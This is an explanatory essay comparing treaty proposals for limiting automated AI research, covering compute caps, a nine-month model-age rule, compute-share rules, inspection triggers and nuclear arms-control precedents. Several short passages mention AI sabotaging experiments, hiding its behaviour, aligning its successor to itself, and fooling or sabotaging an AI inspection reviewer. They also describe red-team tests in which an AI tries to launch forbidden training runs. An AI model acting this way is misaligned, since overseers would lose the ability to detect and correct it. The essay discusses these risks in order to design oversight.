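A treaty needs skilled auditors inside the laboratory to judge whether researchers understand their own project. Some proposals avoid having to judge this, or how much of the work AI has done, by limiting what AI research depends on: large training runs, freedom to work on certain topics, and help from recent AI models.

Two of these proposals are detailed enough to examine closely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed rules for American companies, which it also considers promising for an international agreement.

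### A draft treaty that counts operations

The treaty's main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these thresholds:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The company submits its code and data first, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run |
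| Above 10^24 | Illegal |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Illegal |

Companies had already trained models above the top limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded 10^24. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty can't recall them. The separate limit on further training would at least prevent large improvements to them.

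To enforce the limits, governments would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size would be a poor way to train a large model.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do. They chose to limit the number of operations instead, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards comes too late if the model is already dangerous. As a precedent for a numerical cap, they cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

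The draft defines superintelligence by ability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

### Which degrees of automation the draft would stop

The training limits alone would not stop any of the four degrees of automation. Suppose the attention team trains a test model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 20 billion word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly an eightieth of the amount that requires approval. An existing AI model could choose the idea, write the code and run dozens of such tests, and only the flagship run that used the result would be illegal.

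The tests would still matter, because better algorithms weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations could match today's run of 10^24 after a little over four years. If AI raised the yearly gain to a factor of ten, this would take two years. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which on its own cut the required compute by an estimated factor of 7.2.

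For this reason the draft also restricts research, in four categories:

- better training methods that significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training AI across scattered chips outside the inspected facilities, or for evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

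An international technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or banned.

The first category would cover the attention project if its expected saving were large enough. The project could then be illegal however much of it was automated, even if people did all the work by hand. A bank could still use AI to automate its entire software department. The restriction depends on the subject of the research, so inspectors never have to work out whether people or AI did it, which is a considerable advantage over a limit on automation.

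Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal at every degree as long as it didn't advance general abilities. A laboratory could exploit this exemption by relabeling general research as applied research. For example, a company that makes hospital software might want a method for skipping comparisons so that its model can read thousands of pages of patient records, but the same method would work just as well in a chatbot. People may not know whether the method advances general abilities until someone tries it on a general model.

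The clause's scope also depends heavily on its wording. Article VIII, a version of the clause on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any improvement in "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It would restrict research that cut a chatbot's electricity bill by 2%, which the MIRI paper's version would probably allow.

### Small experiments and AI workers

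A ban on research is much harder to verify than a cap on training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations in total. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

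Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep undeclared, could run about 500 projects of 10^21 operations each per year. A small human team would struggle to think up and code that many, but AI agents might manage it.

This is less alarming for two reasons. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, and a larger number of chips is easier to find. Second, under the draft treaty, training runs that require approval could use only techniques on an approved list. A secret discovery therefore couldn't be used in a declared run, though it could still be used in a hidden one.

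Scher expects that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative. It also depends on how much AI helps the people who continue. If AI made each of them ten times as productive, 10% of the researchers could do as much work as all of them did before the ban.

The draft treaty was designed for weaker AI. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on whether anyone was training a new model, which is much easier to verify than what a finished model is being used for. By November 2026, METR was attributing most of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. The draft acknowledges that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a treaty must also control how people use existing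 models.

Scher's later list of 28 ways to verify a research ban includes two such controls: monitoring what AI models are working on and restricting chips to running approved models. He points out that automation makes inspection easier in one respect, because close surveillance of AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of people.

### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project would let AI research continue but allow only older AI models to help with it. Under its best-guess version of the rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic has a similar rule, but a new model must wait only 14 days, about a twentieth as long, before it may help improve its successors.

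If models gain about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent pace, a nine-month lag would put the newest permitted model about 11 points behind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, nine months contains 2.25 doublings, so the permitted model would handle tasks about a fifth as long (2^2.25 ≈ 4.8). When the newest model could do a job that takes a person 24 hours, researchers would have to use one that could manage about five hours.

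In late November 2026, the rule would have allowed Anthropic to use Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but none of the stronger models that followed. Although Claude led almost none of the company's research that month, agents running on Opus 4.6 did well in the study of training with a weak supervisor. The rule would have slowed automated experimentation without stopping it, and it doesn't forbid any of the four degrees.

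A minimum age for models that help with research lengthens the feedback loop. Suppose each generation doubles capability and takes three months to build. If each model must also wait nine months before it can help build the next, a full cycle takes a year, and yearly growth falls from sixteenfold to twofold. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep training new models with help from older ones during the wait.

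The rule has more effect when progress is fast. If models improved by 30 index points a year, the permitted model would be more than 22 points behind. The AI Futures Project thinks that people who doubt AI will accelerate sharply might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging AI research, or of shaping its successor to share its goals, could do so.

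Another benefit is that the public would probably get each model before researchers could use it for AI research, which would give society more warning of what was coming. But this also creates a loophole, because a researcher who couldn't use the newest model at work could ask it for advice at home from an ordinary customer account.

Drafters would also have to decide when a model has finished training. Companies often keep adjusting their models after release. If adjustments didn't restart the nine-month clock, a company could gradually turn an old model into a new one. The MIRI draft's definition of training would help, because it covers any process that optimises a model's parameters. It would still miss improvements to the software around a model, such as Locus.

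### A fixed ceiling for research models

The group also mentions a capability ceiling, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it scored below a set level on the Epoch index. This would fix a weakness of the nine-month rule, which lets the permitted models keep improving. If models gained 15 points a year, the best permitted model would be 30 points better after two years under the nine-month rule, but no better under a fixed ceiling.

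A ceiling on helpers also avoids the problem that led MIRI to count operations, because a helper model already exists and auditors can test it before it joins the research. But the ceiling would not limit the models that companies build. People and AI below the ceiling could go on developing much stronger models to sell.

The group considers this option more complicated than a minimum age, probably because a date is harder to dispute than a test score. It thinks the United States, acting alone, could hold a ceiling constant only if the ceiling were fairly high. An international agreement might be able to set it lower, since foreign rivals would face the same limit.

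### Dividing up the chips

Another approach, which the AI Futures Project studied more closely, is to limit how much compute companies can spend on making AI more capable. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including experiments, training and AI agents doing research. If the customer share were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause.

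Publication is meant to spare auditors from distinguishing safety research from work that makes AI more capable, since much research does both. A company that used its safety compute to find a better training method would have to pay for the research and then share the result with its competitors. The rule would still require some judgement, because full publication would discourage safety researchers from using the company's best secret methods, which might make their work less relevant. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and letting auditors approve exceptions.

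Companies could also use their customers to get around the rule. An outside firm could rent a model to produce training data and sell it back. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. But a startup that sells automated research could still rent the newest model to study new training methods. That would count as customer use, and the model's developer could benefit if the startup published its findings.

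Limiting AI R&D to a fixed share of a company's compute doesn't set a fixed limit either. If a company that now spends 60% of its compute on AI R&D cut this to 5%, its research compute would fall twelvefold. But if its total compute tripled every year, its research compute would return to the original level in about two years and three months. The company could also automate all the research it did with that 5%.

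### What an inspector would have to see

| Rule | What the inspector needs | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | The location and use of chips, plus the code and data for larger runs | Fairly little, once the chips have been found |
| Research restrictions | What people and AI are working on, even on small clusters | Whether the work advances general AI |
| Nine-month rule | When each model finished training and what it has worked on since | Whether that work was AI research |
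| Capability ceiling | The same work records and reliable test scores | Whether it was AI research, and whether the scores reflect the model's real ability |
| 70% for customers | Records of chip use and of who the customers are | Whether the work secretly benefits the company's own research |
| 25% for published safety work | Complete records to compare with what the company published | What the company may withhold |

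For the nine-month rule, auditors would have to distinguish AI research from other software work. The AI Futures Project thinks this "seems doable with some iteration" but doesn't offer a test. Auditors could easily distinguish inventing a new attention pattern from repairing a bank's payment page, but other cases are harder. For example, an engineer might ask the newest model to speed up the software that runs a chatbot. Customers would get faster answers, but the same software might also generate training material for the next model. Similarly, Claude's repair of Anthropic's crashing cluster looked like routine maintenance, but it rescued training jobs.

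One solution would be to classify work by the systems it changes or runs on. The treaty could count as AI research anything that changes the code, data or experiments behind a future model, or that runs on a research cluster. Companies would register those systems and allow only permitted models to connect to them. A customer's agent could then do any other software work without an auditor having to judge it.

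This would be fairly effective against automated engineering and experimentation, which require constant access to code and chips, but much less effective against automated research direction. A person can't easily copy thousands of code changes from a forbidden model by hand, but she can remember its advice to abandon one project and start another.

AI could help with the checking. Scher describes a system in which AI would screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted the right code every time, that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer, and that the reviewer wasn't sabotaging the inspection.

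Physical limits on chips would help with only part of the problem. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training on the chips reserved for customers. But an AI agent doing research is itself a finished model, so slow cables would not stop it from planning experiments or writing code for the next model.

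### Limits on pace and limits on risk

The AI Futures Project calls its own rules "imperfect proxies" for its goal of reducing risk. A fixed compute share, for example, would create most of the extra time while AI was still relatively weak, but the group thinks time is most valuable later. In its modelling, the nine-month rule distributes time better, with faster progress at first and slower progress at higher levels of capability.

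Both rules also treat safe and dangerous research alike. Neither would reward a company for choosing a safer design that needed ten times as much compute. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, a slower pace would probably help, but withdrawing the model would be more urgent.

The group would ideally limit the risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's plans would lead to catastrophe, and the government would cap it. In the group's example, the cap is about 1% a month for each of three companies. If all three ran that risk, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months.

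The group admits that such estimates are subjective. Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Breaches of a compute rule are easier to prove. That advantage would matter even more between rival governments, which would have to agree on assessors before they could use such estimates.

### Harmless work, human progress and growing compute

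All these rules would restrict some useful work. The nine-month rule would keep the best models out of safety research, testing and the monitoring of other AI. The group would like to exempt these uses, but not if exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It suggests instead allowing companies to do AI safety research only with the compute set aside for published work.

The MIRI draft would allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either the United States or China could veto them. A hospital's access to better AI might then depend on relations between the two governments.

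People would also keep improving AI without the newest models. The threefold yearly gain that worries Scher and colleagues comes from a study published in early 2024, before AI did much of the research. Removing AI from research altogether might therefore only return progress to its earlier pace. The AI Futures Project expects people would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could also stockpile training data before the rule took effect.

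Only the MIRI draft is also meant to stop progress by human researchers, and even a complete halt might become unstable as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. As compute grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

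The MIRI draft would let the governing countries limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which could slow the growth in computing power. It would do less to slow improvements in algorithms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that, in the long run, better algorithms would probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on large clusters would then no longer cover all the hardware that could be used to build it.

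## How a treaty could use a degree of automation

Negotiators could use a degree of automation in three ways. It could be their reason for capping something easier to count, and the treaty would then not need to mention automation. Similarly, MIRI's draft limits the number of operations in a training run because MIRI fears what larger models could do. The degree could also be a trigger, so that a government whose laboratory reached it had to accept an inspection or join talks. Finally, the treaty could forbid that degree of automation.

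| Use of the degree | Possible wording | What an inspector has to establish | If the inspector gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a cap | No training run may exceed a stated number of operations | The size of the run | A run that is too large goes ahead, or a lawful one stops |
| Trigger | If AI agents use more than a stated share of research computing, the government must accept a visit | That the share has probably passed the limit | Inspectors make a needless visit or miss a necessary one |
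| Ban | No AI may decide which large training runs to start | Who made the decision | A government faces a false accusation, or a violation continues |

A phrase like "substantially automated research" would do little harm in a preamble explaining a compute cap, but if a ban relied on it, rival governments would dispute what each word meant.

### From a feared degree to a compute cap

Suppose two governments fear AI that can do the work of a new researcher at an AI company, and have agreed on a secret test for that ability. To set a cap on training compute, they would give the test to existing models and find the one that passed with the least. Say, for illustration, that training this model took 10^26 operations. The true minimum could be lower, since a developer might have been able to train a passing model with less.

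They would then subtract a margin, because better methods will let later models pass with less compute. If they planned to revise the cap every two years, they would have to set it low enough that a model built under it with the methods of two years later still wouldn't pass. They might also allow for one jump as large as the transformer's 7.2-fold saving in compute.

| Step | If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 10-fold a year |
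|---|---|---|
| Least compute of a model that passed | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After two years of better methods | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| After one transformer-sized jump as well | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

Economists have cited both rates as estimates of recent progress, but the resulting caps differ by a factor of 11. Software such as Locus, which gets more out of the same model, would justify an even larger margin.

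To make the revisions, the governments would have to keep measuring how fast methods improve. One metric that Chan and colleagues propose is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They consider it fairly feasible to measure, though accurate figures might require training extra models that companies would have no other use for. Tests on small models could also understate the improvement. In a comparison they cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other gains also grow with scale, a cap based on small experiments would be too high.

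Drafters would also have to decide how to count the training compute of a small model that learned from a large model's answers. If they counted only the small model's own training, the least compute needed for a given degree of automation could be tiny, and a cap based on it might outlaw harmless models. If they also counted the large model's training, the cap would be higher, but a laboratory that already had a large model could use it to train capable small ones legally.

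For now, outsiders can't take the first step. Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024, although EU law requires some disclosure. There seem to be no reliable public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Governments would have to get the figures from the companies in confidence, and a government that wanted a high cap could overstate how much compute its companies' models had needed.

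A more basic weakness is that the method requires a model that has already reached the degree of automation that drafters fear, so it can't prevent the first such model. Drafters could instead start from a lower degree, such as automated experimentation, and accept a stricter cap than the danger requires. Some degrees can't be converted into a limit on training compute at all. For example, Anthropic's doubling threshold describes the pace of AI progress, which depends on staff, chips and many models together, so it doesn't correspond to the compute in any one training run.

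### What could trigger an inspection

A threshold for inspection can be much less precise than a threshold for a ban, because a false alarm leads to a visit rather than a shutdown. Chan and colleagues rate how easy each of their metrics would be to collect, and several look suitable for triggering inspections.

| Metric | What inspectors would look at | How easy to collect | How it could mislead |
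|---|---|---|---|
| Use of compute | Chips running the company's own AI agents, compared with chips serving customers | Moderate to high | More efficient agents need fewer chips for the same work |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of all R&D spending | High | Chip prices or training budgets can rise |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority | Moderate to high | A company may keep its staff until the last human task disappears |
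| Researchers' time | Software that records how much of the day goes on directing and checking AI | Moderate | It misses thinking done away from the screen |
| AI in major decisions | A questionnaire attached to each approval of a large training run or release | Low to moderate | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | People may grant exceptions or approve without reading |
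| Subversion incidents | Cases where AI sabotaged an experiment or hid its behaviour | Low to moderate | AI may avoid detection |

None of these metrics would be safe to use alone. Suppose a laboratory spends $8 billion a year on compute for research and $2 billion on everything else, a capital share of 80%. If chip prices double, the share rises to 89% with no further automation. A sensible trigger might therefore require two or more metrics to move together. Chan and colleagues say they would be much more concerned if AI took a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work also increased.

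Governments may also do better to watch for rapid change than for a fixed level. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to AI coding would have set off almost any trigger based on growth. Governments could then have asked why it happened without first agreeing on what share was dangerous.

Companies would resist handing over some of this information. Chan and colleagues rate data on compute use and AI's part in major decisions as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn a company's strategy from it. They suggest that governments collect such data confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Two governments could use these totals to start a conversation, but they couldn't tell from them whether a single laboratory was far ahead of the others.

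Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, and they might barely change when a laboratory automates the last human task, such as choosing the research direction. A trigger should therefore take effect well before that point, while inspectors still have time to inspect the laboratory.

### What a ban would need

An inspector who alleges a violation needs evidence that the accused government can't easily explain away. Shares and averages are poor evidence for this purpose. A specific act, such as an AI starting a large training run without a person's approval, is easier to prove.

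Permission lists are a natural place to look for such acts. They could cover starting training runs, releasing models, changing the code that a company's products run on, and opening sensitive data. A summary like "AI cannot change production code by itself" also reveals fairly little. But Chan and colleagues warn that written permissions may not match what happens in practice.

Inspectors could test a laboratory's compliance by having an AI try to break the rule. One proposed metric measures how often a company's safeguards catch an AI instructed to sabotage experiments or tamper with results. In a treaty inspection, the AI could try to start a forbidden run in a copy of the laboratory's systems. If it succeeded, the laboratory would fail, even if no AI had ever started one on the real systems. This test suits the Beijing wording, which covers what an AI is "able to" do. However, a laboratory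 could connect better safeguards to the copy than to its real systems.

### Three lines from nuclear arms control

Nuclear treaties have used a precise number, a deliberately undefined word and a technical threshold for inspectors. All three approaches have worked to some extent, for reasons that only partly apply to AI.

The 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests that MIRI cites comes from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The limit was precise, but compliance was hard to verify because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could put instruments at the other's test site. Each had to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic waves recorded far away. The rock under the American site in Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same size. In the 1980s the Reagan administration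 accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the measurements were consistent with compliance.

The two governments made progress by measuring explosions together. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and in 1990 the governments agreed on a new protocol with on-site measurement. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The parties had also accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody could predict an explosion's size exactly.

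A numerical limit is of little use until both sides agree how to measure it and how much error to tolerate. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic vary widely and would cause a similar dispute. Unlike an underground explosion, though, automated research doesn't register on instruments in other countries. AI negotiators also wouldn't have 16 years to work on the measurements.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 took the opposite approach. It forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and doesn't define an explosion. Negotiators therefore didn't have to list every permitted experiment, and the ban covers designs that nobody had thought of. The United States interprets the ban as allowing no explosive yield and has accused Russia of experiments that break this standard, which Russia denies. The treaty has never entered into force.

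The vague word "explosion" works as well as it does because everybody agrees that a 150-kiloton blast is one, and the dispute is about tiny experiments. If a treaty banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it, the dispute would be about the everyday work of every leading laboratory. Physicists can also point to a real boundary, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Economists have proposed a similar boundary for AI progress, but nobody can yet measure it well enough to say which side a laboratory is on.

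The "significant quantity" is the closest parallel to a compute cap derived from a degree. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses the term for the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. A country may legally own far more, but the figure sets how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon, which determines how soon inspectors must detect a loss.

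Critics have argued for decades that a skilled country could make a bomb with much less plutonium, but the agency still uses the figure. A shared estimate can be useful to inspectors even if it is imperfect. An AI treaty could likewise base the time between inspections on how quickly a laboratory could automate its research.

The figure of 8 kilograms can stay in place because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year. The compute needed for a given AI ability may fall to a third each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell that fast, the figure would have to be about 100 grams after four years.

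### What AI researchers think of red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers whether governments could draw a useful line. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

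Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even these 20 were split on red lines, which the study defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

Some thought a precise line would miss the real risk and an abstract one would be impossible to apply. A researcher at a leading company expected it to be "a nightmare to get people to verify" their compliance, and others thought enforcement might require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work, while one drawn too late would do nothing. Another company researcher suspected that AI would pass whatever threshold governments chose and that this would not matter much.

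A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Two rival governments might still want a red line because a more sophisticated limit would require judgement, and neither would trust the other's judgement.

Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on automation, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Their objections to thresholds apply mostly to those that would trigger a ban. A threshold that triggers reporting or inspection can be imprecise, and a government can correct a badly timed one without much harm. Reporting would matter more if companies stopped releasing their best research models. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release.

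The sample is small, and it is far from random because ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the automation that companies reported in 2026, and those reports may have changed some participants' views in either direction.

### Conditional thresholds instead of a general slowdown

The Institute for Progress proposes a rule that would take effect only once AI research became dangerous. Experts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work. The company could use them to serve customers, develop new applications, make AI safer or strengthen society's defences against threats such as cyberattacks.

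The main argument for a conditional rule over a general slowdown is that it would do little harm if the feared acceleration never came. Slowing all AI development would immediately delay economic growth and possible medical treatments, even if there turned out to be no acceleration to prevent. The Institute thinks AI could still improve much faster than today under its proposal, as long as jumps like Anthropic's Mythos model didn't come every day. It also worries that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

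The plan's weakness is that it depends on thresholds the Institute doesn't supply, and on someone noticing in time that a company has exceeded one. When the Institute published its report in August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup, but Anthropic's did. By November, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for dangerous acceleration had been met. A government that had begun its analysis in August might not have had any thresholds ready by then.

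Under a treaty, each government would also want to keep watching the chips after they are moved out of research, since a company could easily move them back.

The Institute wants the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports and extend its lead over China, which would give the United States more time and bargaining power. It also wants the two countries to jointly develop guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. These aims can conflict. A larger lead might make it safer for the United States to slow down, but China may be reluctant to accept thresholds that preserve its disadvantage.

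### When the limits would end

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a compute cap between the NATO countries and China could end. Finke looked at earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered how a single country could leave.

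Finke wants any condition for relaxing a cap to reflect the real level of risk, preserve some national freedom, be easy to verify and have a precedent, in that order of importance. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the risk directly, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. Companies would also try to satisfy the wording of any condition without making AI safer.

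He recommends combining several approaches. The limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would work out when development could safely continue. The cap could then rise in steps. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

The treaty would need a way to move the cap in both directions. Governments would have to lower it as methods improved, to keep the same abilities out of reach, and raise it when they decided that those abilities were safe. If the same committee did both, a country that wanted more freedom could block the reductions and wait for better methods to bring those abilities within reach.

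The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice at once could resume their own work in time. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had shorter notice periods.

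The same reasoning leads to a worse result for a limit on automation. A country outside the treaty that already had chips and a capable model could hand its research to AI in days, without building anything. A notice period that short would make the treaty very easy to leave, but a longer one would keep members bound while an outsider moved ahead.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but no public agreement between them limits automated research. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). After their September meeting, the White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

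The US and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is the nearest thing so far to a trigger. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement left open which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

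Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under either version, a laboratory could automate all its research without reporting anything, as long as no such incident occurred. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, includes unexpected behaviour during AI research among the possible incidents, which would come closer to covering research automation.

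On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

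Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but that claim needs better confirmation. The article also says the leaders discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it.

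Like the Beijing rule on AI that improves itself, the military statement requires a human role but doesn't specify how large it must be. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The two governments therefore seem willing to endorse human control in principle, at least where they give up little by doing so. A similar statement about AI research would affect their most valuable companies, and each side would want to check that the other was keeping its word.

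Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. The leaders' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension over technology before then.
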